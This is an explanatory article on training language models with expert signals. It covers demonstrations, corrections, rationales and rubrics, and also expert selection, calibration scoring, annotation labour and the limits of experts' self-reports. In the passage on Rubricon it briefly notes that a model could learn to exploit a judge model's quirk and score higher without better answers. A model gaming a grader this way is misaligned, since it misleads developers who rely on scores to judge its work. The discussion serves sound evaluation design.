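# Using expert demonstrations and rationales to train AI systems

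## What it means to train an AI system on expert signals

An expert signal is anything a skilled person supplies that a developer uses to train an AI system or to check it, such as a finished piece of work or a verdict on the system's output. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This gives it wide knowledge, but no particular tendency to do a job the way a good practitioner would. Developers therefore train it further, and when the job is medicine, law or engineering, they pay doctors, lawyers and engineers to help.

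### Six kinds of signal

A hospital might use a model to advise triage nurses, who decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. A nurse types in a short description: a man of 58, jaw aching since breakfast, sweating, blood pressure normal, no chest pain. It looks like a toothache but may be a heart attack. To train the model on cases like this, the hospital could ask a senior nurse for any of six kinds of signal.

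| Signal | What the expert supplies | For the man with the aching jaw |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A verdict from a fixed set of options | "Urgency 2", on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 |
| Comparison | A choice between two outputs | "Answer A is better than answer B" |
| Demonstration | A record of the expert doing the task | The nurse's own advice: "Do an ECG (a heart tracing) within ten minutes and keep him where staff can see him" |
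| Correction | A change to something the model produced | The draft "urgency 4, probably dental" becomes "urgency 2, possible heart attack" |
| Rationale | Reasons for an answer or action | "Jaw pain with sweating can mean a heart attack even without chest pain, and normal blood pressure does not rule one out" |
| Rubric | A list of weighted criteria for a good answer | "+5 calls for an ECG within ten minutes; +2 asks about breathlessness; −5 sends him to wait as a dental case" |

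Demonstrations and corrections are easy to confuse because both can end in the same sentence of advice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) defines a demonstration as a sequence of situations and actions drawn from the expert's own policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action. It doesn't depend on the learner's behaviour. A correction starts from a learner's attempt $\xi$ and adds a change $\Delta\xi$ such that $\xi + \Delta\xi$ is better than $\xi$, though the result may still be mediocre. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a demonstration also tends to cover a whole episode and a correction only a few steps. In triage, a recording of the nurse's entire conversation with the man would be a demonstration, and changing his score from 4 to 2 would be a correction.

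Rationales and rubrics also overlap, but a rubric need not contain reasons. The table gives the dental answer a score of −5 but doesn't include the reason, which is that sweating makes that answer dangerous.

### How a signal changes a model

A language model is also a policy. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside it.

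In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer picks a target text and raises its probability. Let $x$ be the description of the patient and $y^*$ the senior nurse's advice, with tokens $y^*_1$, $y^*_2$ and so on. For one such pair, in the notation of Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, training lowers

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})$$

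where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ and $|y^*|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose that after the words "Do an" the model gives "ECG" a probability of 0.02. That token adds 3.9 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.7. The formula weights every token equally, so the nurse's turn of phrase counts for as much as the ECG. Each prediction also starts from the nurse's own preceding words and never from the model's, which means SFT gives the model no practice at recovering from a bad opening of its own.

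Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no expert text to copy. The model writes several attempts at the same case, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. If the score comes from a rubric, Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write it as a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

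where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $c_k$ and $s$ is the score on that criterion, in the simplest case 1 if the answer $y$ meets the description and 0 if it does not. Say the triage model writes four answers. One calls for the ECG and asks about breathlessness (7 points), two call for the ECG only (5 each), and one sends the man to wait with the dental cases (−5). A common recipe, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 4.7, so the four answers get +0.85, +0.43, +0.43 and −1.71. Training makes the first three more likely and the last a good deal less likely. Many developers also subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

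The score ranks only the answers the model wrote and doesn't show it a better one. If all four attempts had treated the man as a dental case, all four would have scored −5, and with no difference between the scores, the model would have learned nothing from his case. This is one reason to begin with demonstrations, which can teach the model to produce the right answer at least some of the time before RL starts.

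Labels and comparisons usually take a detour. The developer trains a second model, a reward model, to predict the expert's verdicts, and then uses its predictions as the score in RL. For comparisons the standard assumption is that the expert prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

and training fits the scores $r$ to the recorded choices. Metz and colleagues put other signals through the same formula. A correction becomes a comparison that the corrected version wins. A demonstration becomes a comparison too, with random behaviour as the loser. They tried this in ten simulated tasks, among them walking robots and highway driving, with a program standing in for the human expert, and in a few of the tasks some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the expert.

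### A target to copy or a check on the result

A developer can use an expert signal, including a demonstration, either as a target for the model to reproduce or as a check on what the model produced by itself. The senior nurse's advice is a target in SFT, but it is a check if a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output, compares the triage model's answer with it. Developers use rubrics almost entirely as checks, because a list of point values would not be a useful answer to a nurse.

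The choice between using expert answers as training targets and grading with an expert rubric matters because a model trained on a target learns to imitate all of it, including features the expert never meant to teach. *WHBench* (2026), a test of language models on women's health, provides both expert answers and a rubric for the same questions. Four to six clinicians answered each question independently, in 94 words on average, while models typically write 200 to 500. The rubric has 23 criteria, including one that deducts 5 points for a safety failure. Using the clinicians' answers as SFT targets would teach the model to be as brief as they were, as well as teaching it the medical content. Training with the rubric would constrain length less, but it would not reward strengths in the clinicians' answers that the rubric's writers did not think to list.

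Once a developer uses a check as a reward, the model is trained to satisfy it, so a high score is no longer independent evidence of good work. Developers usually address this by keeping some expert material out of training. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions with expert-written rubrics, but used machine-generated rubrics for the reward. It then tested the model on 500 other prompts using the experts' rubrics. Training with Rubricon's rubrics led to higher test scores than training with those from the strongest rival generator at every point measured. However, the test was not fully independent of training because the same judge model applied the rubrics in both. If the trained model had learned to exploit a quirk of that judge, its test score would have risen even if its answers had not improved.

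### From stated rules to recorded behaviour

Researchers in the 1970s tried to get expertise into computers by asking experts for it directly. Their programs, called expert systems, stored a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules and chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's account of the project, reproduces a session in which a user types in a rule: if an organism from the blood is a Gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen and probably entered through the gut, it is probably a bacteroides. The program then prompts the user to rate the conclusion's certainty from 1 to 10, and the user types 9.

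Rules like this one produced good advice. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, collected prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases from MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists and several others. Eight outside specialists then graded them without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against a mean of 55.5% for the faculty. But ten cases is a small sample, and the graders disagreed with each other. For one patient, four of them chose the same drug as MYCIN and the other four marked that choice unacceptable. Hospitals never used the program. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same account, the team never ran its planned trial on the wards and retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978.

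Getting the rules from the experts was slow. An expert told an engineer what to add, and the engineer changed the program and reran old cases. They discussed whatever had broken, then the expert tried new cases until something else failed and the cycle began again. *Knowledge Engineering* lists this loop among the key problems in building an expert system. The team had already had this difficulty with DENDRAL, an earlier chemistry program, and described it as a bottleneck. The field later called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

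A program can learn rules from experts' decisions instead of relying on the rules experts state. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) compared both methods on the same problem. One set of rules recorded how plant pathologists described their own diagnostic method, and a learning program derived the other from a few hundred diagnoses that plant pathologists had made. On 340 cases, the stated rules ranked the right disease first 71.8% of the time and the learned rules 97.6%. But the stated rules included the right disease somewhere in their list of candidates in 96.9% of cases. The pathologists could evidently name the relevant symptoms, but their descriptions did not convey how much each symptom should count when two diseases both fitted.

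Learning from recorded behaviour also made it possible to teach systems skills for which nobody had usable rules. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a neural network to steer a van using input from a video camera and a laser rangefinder. The network needed less than five minutes of a human driver's responses to the road, and no explanation from the driver.

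Researchers have also applied this idea to written work, using language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed requests. OpenAI chose 40 contractors with a screening test. The contractors wrote answers for a supervised fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their rankings of model outputs for 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning against that reward model then used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Training on these contractors' own answers and rankings would favour InstructGPT in their comparisons, but contractors who had supplied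 no training data preferred it at about the same rate.

Zhang and colleagues report that SFT followed by RL is still the most common sequence, though the sources of reward have changed. For mathematics and code, developers often use a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as matching a known final answer or passing a unit test. Triage advice has no such check, so developers use rubrics instead, and the expert's role may be to edit them. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a medical model improved considerably when trained on automatically drafted rubrics, and improved further when doctors edited the drafts first.

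### What experts cannot say and what they wrongly expect

The soybean result is an example of tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot readily put into words. *Knowledge Engineering* suggests that the vocabulary a specialist uses with a novice is too limited for expert problem-solving. Recording an expert's behaviour helps, but the record can omit what the expert responded to. A triage nurse may move a man up the queue because his skin colour looks wrong, when the typed description doesn't mention his colour. A model trained on her urgency labels can then only link the label to other details in the description.

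Experts are also poor at predicting what a learner will do with the material they give it. MYCIN's builders had assumed that a doctor could write a rule without knowing how the program would use it, but they found that doctors sometimes needed to know this. Some doctors also wanted to see similar rules before deciding how certain a new one should be. The mismatch is harder to foresee with language models, because no one can directly see what a model has learned from an example. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on correct, carefully reasoned solutions to mathematics problems, its accuracy fell for the first few passes through the data, then rose above its starting level, then slipped again. The "expert" was a stronger AI model, DeepSeek-R1, whose writing style differed sharply from the learner's, and human experts may differ from a learner in other ways. Still,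 a senior nurse who wrote a thousand pieces of excellent advice would probably not expect the triage model's performance to drop at first.

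## Choosing the experts and the kind of signal to ask for

Training a model on expert judgements makes sense only if the judgements are good, and some professionals with decades of practice do parts of their job no better than a beginner. A developer therefore has to decide whose judgement to copy, and on which tasks, before deciding what kind of signal to ask for.

### When an expert's judgement deserves copying

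The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who chose good plans under time pressure without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they nevertheless agreed on when to trust a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues reliably predict what happens later, and the person must have had enough practice there, with quick and clear feedback.

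Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive, because sick infants show early signs and the nurse soon learns whether she was right. Stock traders get quick feedback too, but public information doesn't predict the price of a share, so they have no cue to learn. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

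Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. Shanteau (1992) gave an influential early statement of this view in *Competence in experts*, which attributed the difference between good and bad expert performance to the task. His review found real skill among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, grain inspectors and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

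Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise, and think it is the norm. An auditor may be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Developers therefore need to choose experts by task more than by profession. A triage nurse usually finds out within hours whether a patient with an aching jaw had a heart attack, so her urgency scores are worth copying. She would probably be just as ready to predict which patients will still be taking their tablets a year later, but she has never had the feedback to learn this. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, describes the same problem in life insurance, where most claims arrive many years after the underwriter's decision.

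A model can sometimes do better than the expert it copies. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements, then tested both on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A clinician's judgement varies from day to day, and the model averages out that variation. But it reproduces any mistake the clinician makes consistently, so developers should worry more about consistent errors that experts share than about occasional lapses.

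If the hospital has a record of what happened to each patient, it may not need the expert's verdict. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones. The mechanical predictions were better in 63 studies, the clinicians' were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. When the outcome is measurable and there are many similar past cases, the outcome is a better label than a professional's prediction of it.

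### Why credentials are not enough

Developers mostly select experts by their credentials and experience. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built a test of AI models from real work in 44 occupations. They required experts to have a strong CV and at least four years in their occupation; the average was 14 years. They also screened candidates with a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

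Years of experience are a weak guide to accuracy. Bolger cites a review of more than fifty comparisons in clinical psychology in which training improved accuracy and experience added almost nothing. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a similar pattern in wound care, where staff looked for skin softened by moisture. Accuracy ranged from 73.1% among those with little work experience to 85% among those with a relevant formal qualification, and it differed significantly by qualification but not by years of work. A credential can therefore be useful if it certifies training in the exact task. General seniority is less useful. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and neither title, age nor employer clearly predicted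 how well they did. Those who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better at judging their own uncertainty.

Experts can't reliably pick the best among themselves. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) had experts predict how they and their peers would do on a set of questions. The experts agreed about who was good, but their rankings were a poor guide to the actual scores. Confidence is also doubtful evidence of skill. It was associated with accuracy in the wound study, but Kahneman and Klein warn that people with no skill at a task can feel just as sure as skilled people.

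### Testing experts with known answers

The alternative is to test the experts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, developed the best-known method, which he called the classical model. An analyst writes calibration questions, usually about ten, to which the analyst has the answers and the experts do not. The hospital might ask how many of the last 1,000 patients who arrived with jaw pain and no chest pain had a heart attack. Each expert answers with three numbers, chosen so that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second, and a 95% chance of being below the third.

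The three numbers cut the range of possible answers into four intervals, and over many questions the truth should fall into them with frequencies $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. Let $s_i$ be the share of the $N$ true values that actually fell into interval $i$ for expert $e$. The calibration score, as Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, define it, is

$$C(e) = \Pr\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

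where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the probability that an expert whose stated chances were right would miss by at least this much through bad luck. Suppose that for nurse A the ten true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 into the four intervals. Her score is 0.83. For nurse B they fall 1, 3, 2 and 4, so half the answers lie outside ranges that should have held nine in ten, and her score is 0.006.

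An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use to anyone. Cooke therefore added an information score $I(e)$, which measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with a flat distribution over all plausible values. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores,

$$w(e) = C(e)\, I(e) \quad \text{if } C(e) \ge \alpha, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

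where the analyst sets the cutoff $\alpha$ to make the weighted combination score as well as possible. Say nurse B's narrow ranges earn an information score of 2.4 and nurse A's only 0.8. The products are 0.015 and 0.66, so nurse A still gets 98% of the weight even without a cutoff. Narrow ranges cannot make up for being wrong, because information scores usually differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several powers of ten.

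Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes that shows how widely calibration can vary among experts with strong credentials. The nine participants' scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. The method gave weight to only two participants. Their weighted combination scored 0.93 for calibration, while a plain average of all nine scored 0.04, although the central estimates were similar.

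Results across many panels are less one-sided. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies with 516 experts, of whom only 133 had calibration scores that passed the usual 5% threshold. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting on held-out questions in 42 of the 49 studies. But the average calibration score was lower with performance weights (0.43 against 0.54), and the advantage came from narrower ranges. Someone who cares more about calibration than narrow ranges might still prefer equal weighting. Cooke, who helped run this comparison, also invented the method. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding, and in *The Classical Model*, the published version of their chapter, they acknowledge that some researchers in the field reject it.

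Luck does not explain the differences between experts, though. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if the experts had differed only by luck.

A developer collecting labels can borrow the idea without the percentiles, by mixing in old cases whose outcomes the hospital knows and trusting each nurse according to her results on them. The test cases must come from the job itself because, as Colson and Cooke note, performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field. Similarly, a nurse who estimates frequencies well may still write confusing advice. Where nobody knows the right answers, the developer can instead check whether an expert treats like cases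 alike and different cases differently, as *Context Matters in Expert Performance* describes. For example, the hospital could show a nurse the same patient twice under different names. This would expose a nurse who is guessing, but not one who is consistently wrong.

### Matching the signal to the task

Having found good experts, a developer can choose among the six kinds of signal largely by working out what the task allows.

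When work can be checked automatically, as much of software engineering can, expert solutions are often a poor use of money. Experts are more useful there for writing hard problems and making sure that the tests measure the right thing. But if the model never solves a problem, RL still needs a few demonstrations to get started. Financial analysis has no such automatic check. For work like this, AI companies have instead spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write the criteria for good work, according to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine.

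Without an automatic check, the kind of signal to ask for depends largely on whether the expert can do the task or only recognise good work. Kahneman and Klein illustrate the difference with a puzzle that asks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky", but everyone can see that it is right. Likewise, weaker chess grandmasters can recognise the merit of a champion's move that they would not have found. An expert who can only recognise good work can still supply comparisons, and perhaps a rubric. An expert whose skill is mostly tacit should instead give labels or demonstrations, because a rubric would leave out most of that skill.

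The developer must also decide whether the method matters or only the result. If only the final answer is labeled, a model gets full credit for a correct answer it reached by bad reasoning. That may be tolerable for sorting photographs, but an auditor's conclusion is worth little without the steps behind it. If the steps matter, the developer needs demonstrations that record them, corrections made along the way, or rationales.

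| Signal | What one item carries | What it costs the expert | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A verdict, at most 2.3 bits on a five-point scale | Reading the case | A short verdict is enough and cases are plentiful |
| Comparison | At most one bit: A or B | Reading both outputs closely | The expert recognises good work but can't easily produce it |
| Demonstration | A whole worked example, including its style | Doing the job | The model rarely succeeds, or the steps matter |
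| Correction | One flaw and its repair | Reading an attempt and fixing part of it | The model is already nearly right |
| Rationale | Reasons that the result leaves out | Extra time on top of another signal | The steps matter and the expert can explain them |
| Rubric | Standards for one task, reusable on any number of attempts | Stating and weighting the criteria | No automatic check exists, but the expert can say what good work needs |

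A bit here is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The figures are upper limits because a predictable verdict carries less information.

### What a budget buys

Triage advice takes minutes to write, so a slower job shows the trade-off better. Suppose a developer wants a model to draft legal memos and has 30,000 dollars. At 150 dollars an hour, that buys 200 hours of a lawyer's time. The lawyer could use those hours to write 25 demonstrations at eight hours each, write 100 rubrics at two hours each, or make 200 comparisons at one hour each.

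Two hundred comparisons would yield at most 200 bits, which is very little for training a reward model. OpenAI collected rankings for more than a hundred times as many prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT. The comparisons are more useful as a test. If the lawyers prefer the new model's memo to the old one's about half the time, 200 comparisons measure that share to within about seven percentage points. The 25 demonstrations would show the model what a finished memo looks like, but they would cover only a small part of legal practice. The 100 rubrics cover four times as many tasks, and a judge model can apply each one to thousands of attempts with no further expert time. A sensible split for this job might be 5 demonstrations, 50 rubrics and 60 comparisons, which also takes 200 hours. The 60 comparisons would reveal only a large improvement, since their margin of error is about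 13 percentage points.

These prices and times are illustrative, and real ones vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of up to 400 dollars an hour for civil rights lawyers, 170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to 120 for software engineers. At 400 dollars an hour, the same budget buys 75 hours, or nine demonstrations. Dzieza describes an advertisement for copywriters with pay starting at 45 dollars an hour.

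The best data on task times comes from GDPval, in which Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to grade a model's attempt at it for the first time. At those speeds, 200 hours would be enough for 29 demonstrations or 110 gradings. Checking professional work is therefore faster than doing it, but by a factor of less than four, not the eight assumed in the example above. An expert can record a comparison with one click, but must first read everything. The 404-minute average is based on the experts' own estimates, which other experts reviewed, so it may be too high or too low.

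Neither budget includes time for quality control. If a second lawyer spent two hours reviewing each one, the 200 hours would cover 20 demonstrations instead of 25.

### How companies buy expert work in 2026

AI developers rarely recruit these experts directly. They buy finished data from intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which find professionals and usually hire them as contractors. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports valuations of 25 billion dollars for Surge and 10 billion for Mercor, founded in 2023. Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. These workforce figures need more caution than the valuations because they come from the companies themselves, and they don't measure how well the workers judge.

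Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers. One, whom he calls Katya, passed an interview with an AI, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people who wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Other workers reviewed the results. On some projects, people also write out the steps behind an ideal answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. On other projects, teams of lawyers or consultants role-play a fictional company and produce a hundred or more emails, minutes and forecasts, which a second team uses to build tasks that the model fails.

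Developers often pay only for tasks that the current model fails, which workers call "stumpers". This avoids spending money on tasks the model can already do, but it also skews the collection towards that model's particular weaknesses, which may have little to do with what matters in the profession.

Review is the main form of quality control. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues screened every task with a model and then had at least three human experts review it, five on average, with revisions between reviews. This process is thorough, but reviewers can only judge what the expert wrote down. Commercial projects also hide their purpose from the people doing the work. The workers Dzieza wrote about knew the developer only as "the client" and the project by a code name. An expert who doesn't know what the model is for can't easily tell which details it needs.

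Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes well-paid but precarious contract work in which even elite specialists are expendable. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and the company cancelled it a few days later. A later project was almost identical but paid 8 dollars an hour less and also required her to defeat the model, with no extra time. Nearly all the workers Dzieza spoke to said demands rose while pay fell and time limits got shorter.

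This affects the data as well as the workers. Mercor uses a program, Insightful, that records working time to the second and prompts workers who stop typing for a few minutes to say whether they are still working. Such a program may not distinguish careful thought about a difficult case from idleness. One screenwriter feared he would be removed for being slow, so he switched it off while he read instructions and finished tasks unpaid. A developer who plans the next budget from the screenwriter's recorded hours will set limits that nobody can meet while recording all their time.

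Some workers respond by using AI. A retail specialist saw the time for each task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring and asked two chatbots how to make her question harder for them. Then she asked another whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, had it reworded. The data companies ban this, and say they need the monitoring to record hours accurately and catch such cheating. Their employees told Dzieza that filtering out machine-written material is a constant struggle. His interviews can't show how common the cheating is, since people with complaints may have been more eager to talk, but they show how machine-written work gets past a reviewer who looks for human-sounding prose.

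When experts submit a chatbot's work as their own, the developer loses an independent source of judgment. A chatbot's answer submitted by a lawyer may be correct, but it adds little that a model didn't already contain, and a rubric written by a chatbot may share the blind spots of the model it grades. Mixing in cases with known answers catches workers who submit bad answers from any source, but it misses a worker whose chatbot gets those cases right and the harder ones wrong.

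## Getting experts to say what they know

Experts leave out much of what they know, usually without noticing, even when they write every word themselves. The best measurements of these omissions come from surgery, because surgeons routinely talk trainees through a procedure and researchers can compare the surgeons' explanations with a list of the steps.

### How much experts leave out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports on three experts at the University of Southern California who taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed the lessons and compared the transcripts with a list of 46 items drawn up with the help of three more surgeons. On average, the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge on the list (10 of 14), 51% of the actions (14 of 27) and 73%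 of the decisions (3.6 of 5). They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions.

Teachers sometimes simplify on purpose to avoid overloading a beginner. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) tried to prevent this in an earlier study at the same university, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*. They filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The department regarded all three as outstanding teachers, but they still left out about half of the 26 steps and more than half of the decisions, such as how hard they could safely push the instrument.

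| | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

These percentages are rough. Each study had only three teachers, and the researchers marked them against lists that also came from experts. In the colonoscopy study, a single analyst compiled the list from later interviews with the same three surgeons. Any step that none of them mentioned would be missing from the list too, so the true share of omissions could be higher. It could also be lower, because a surgeon who "omitted" a step may do the procedure differently. The colonoscopy paper also gives two lengths for its list of decisions, 14 and 16. But these problems are unlikely to fully explain gaps this large.

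### Why practised steps go unsaid

Discussions of tacit knowledge usually start with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". He knew how to ride a bicycle, for instance, but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance. He explained that we rely on some things in order to attend to something else. We can describe what we attend to, but we are unsure or ignorant of what we merely rely on. Polanyi also thought that turning our full attention to a detail we rely on destroys its meaning. If he was right, asking an expert to concentrate harder may not help. For example, a triage nurse who studies the exact shade of a patient's skin may stop seeing that he looks ill.

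Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave a more mechanical account. People can report what passes through short-term memory, which holds whatever they are attending to, perhaps four items at a time. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head has to hold 315, the product of 7 and 45, briefly and can report it. Someone who adds 3 and 4 just gets 7, with no intermediate result to report. Enough practice can make a task that once felt like the multiplication feel like the addition. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run much faster but hides its intermediate steps. They cite an experiment in which people learned pairs of words, often through a third word that linked them. After ten extra rounds of practice, significantly fewer people reported using the link.

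On this account, routine cases are the hardest to learn about by asking. A nurse who has seen hundreds of heart attacks recognises the next one at once, and recognition leaves almost nothing in short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon note that people who are thinking aloud tend not to mention the information that led them straight to the right action, and that a researcher observed something similar in chess grandmasters. Experts also leave gaps like this when they write mathematics.

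### When a stated reason is wrong

An expert may also give a reason that had little to do with the decision. This can do more damage than leaving a reason out, because a model trained on the explanation learns the wrong reason.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often misreport the causes of their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

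In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word association task. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

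Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a judgement, they may consult a general theory about what would lead someone to it, rather than any memory of how they made it. In one experiment, they gave 152 students an extract from a novel and removed a description of a baby's messy crib from some copies. The removal made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who read the description said it had made the extract more moving. Students who hadn't read the description predicted nearly the same thing. If people's reports about themselves match a stranger's guess, both probably come from the same general theory.

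On this view, the reason an expert gives can still be correct if the real cause was easy to notice and is the kind of thing people expect to matter. Sweating would meet both conditions for the man with the aching jaw. But if the nurse scored him as urgent partly because she had missed a heart attack the week before, she would probably still say it was the sweating.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their experiments have limits. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also don't rule out that people can report accurately if they are interrupted while making a judgement.

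Ericsson and Simon accepted the findings but disputed what they meant. They argued that a shopper who never attended to the position of the stockings had no memory of it to report, and so had to guess. Many of the other questions also asked for things people could not have remembered, such as how they would have reacted under different conditions. Ericsson and Simon recommended asking people to think aloud, which means saying whatever comes to mind during the task without explaining it. When people have to explain their thinking, they attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, which changes how they do the task. For example, they may start looking for the option they can best justify instead of the best option.

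When people report what they were attending to, their words can match their behaviour very closely. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But a person sorting cards by a simple rule has the rule in mind, which is often not true of a nurse at a busy desk. Most of the evidence for and against the accuracy of such reports comes from students and shoppers, not professionals at work. Johansson, Hall and colleagues observed in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that nobody was running a research programme to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, although Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies.

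The two positions differ less than they seem to. Experts who think aloud say little that is false but leave a lot out, as the colonoscopy surgeons demonstrated. They fill some of these gaps when they explain their work afterwards, but partly by guessing.

### What this means for collecting rationales

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a developer should treat an expert's rationale as a hypothesis and test it against the expert's decisions. A nurse who says that sweating made a case urgent should usually rate the same case as less urgent without the sweating. If her rating doesn't change, the reason she gave was probably wrong or incomplete.

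According to Ericsson and Simon, experts should speak about one particular case, during the task or immediately afterwards. A general question such as "How do you recognise a heart attack?" invites a textbook answer. They also cite evidence that people express fewer ideas, and different ones, in writing than in speech, because writing encourages them to censor themselves. Developers who collect rationales through a text box may therefore lose material that a voice recording would keep.

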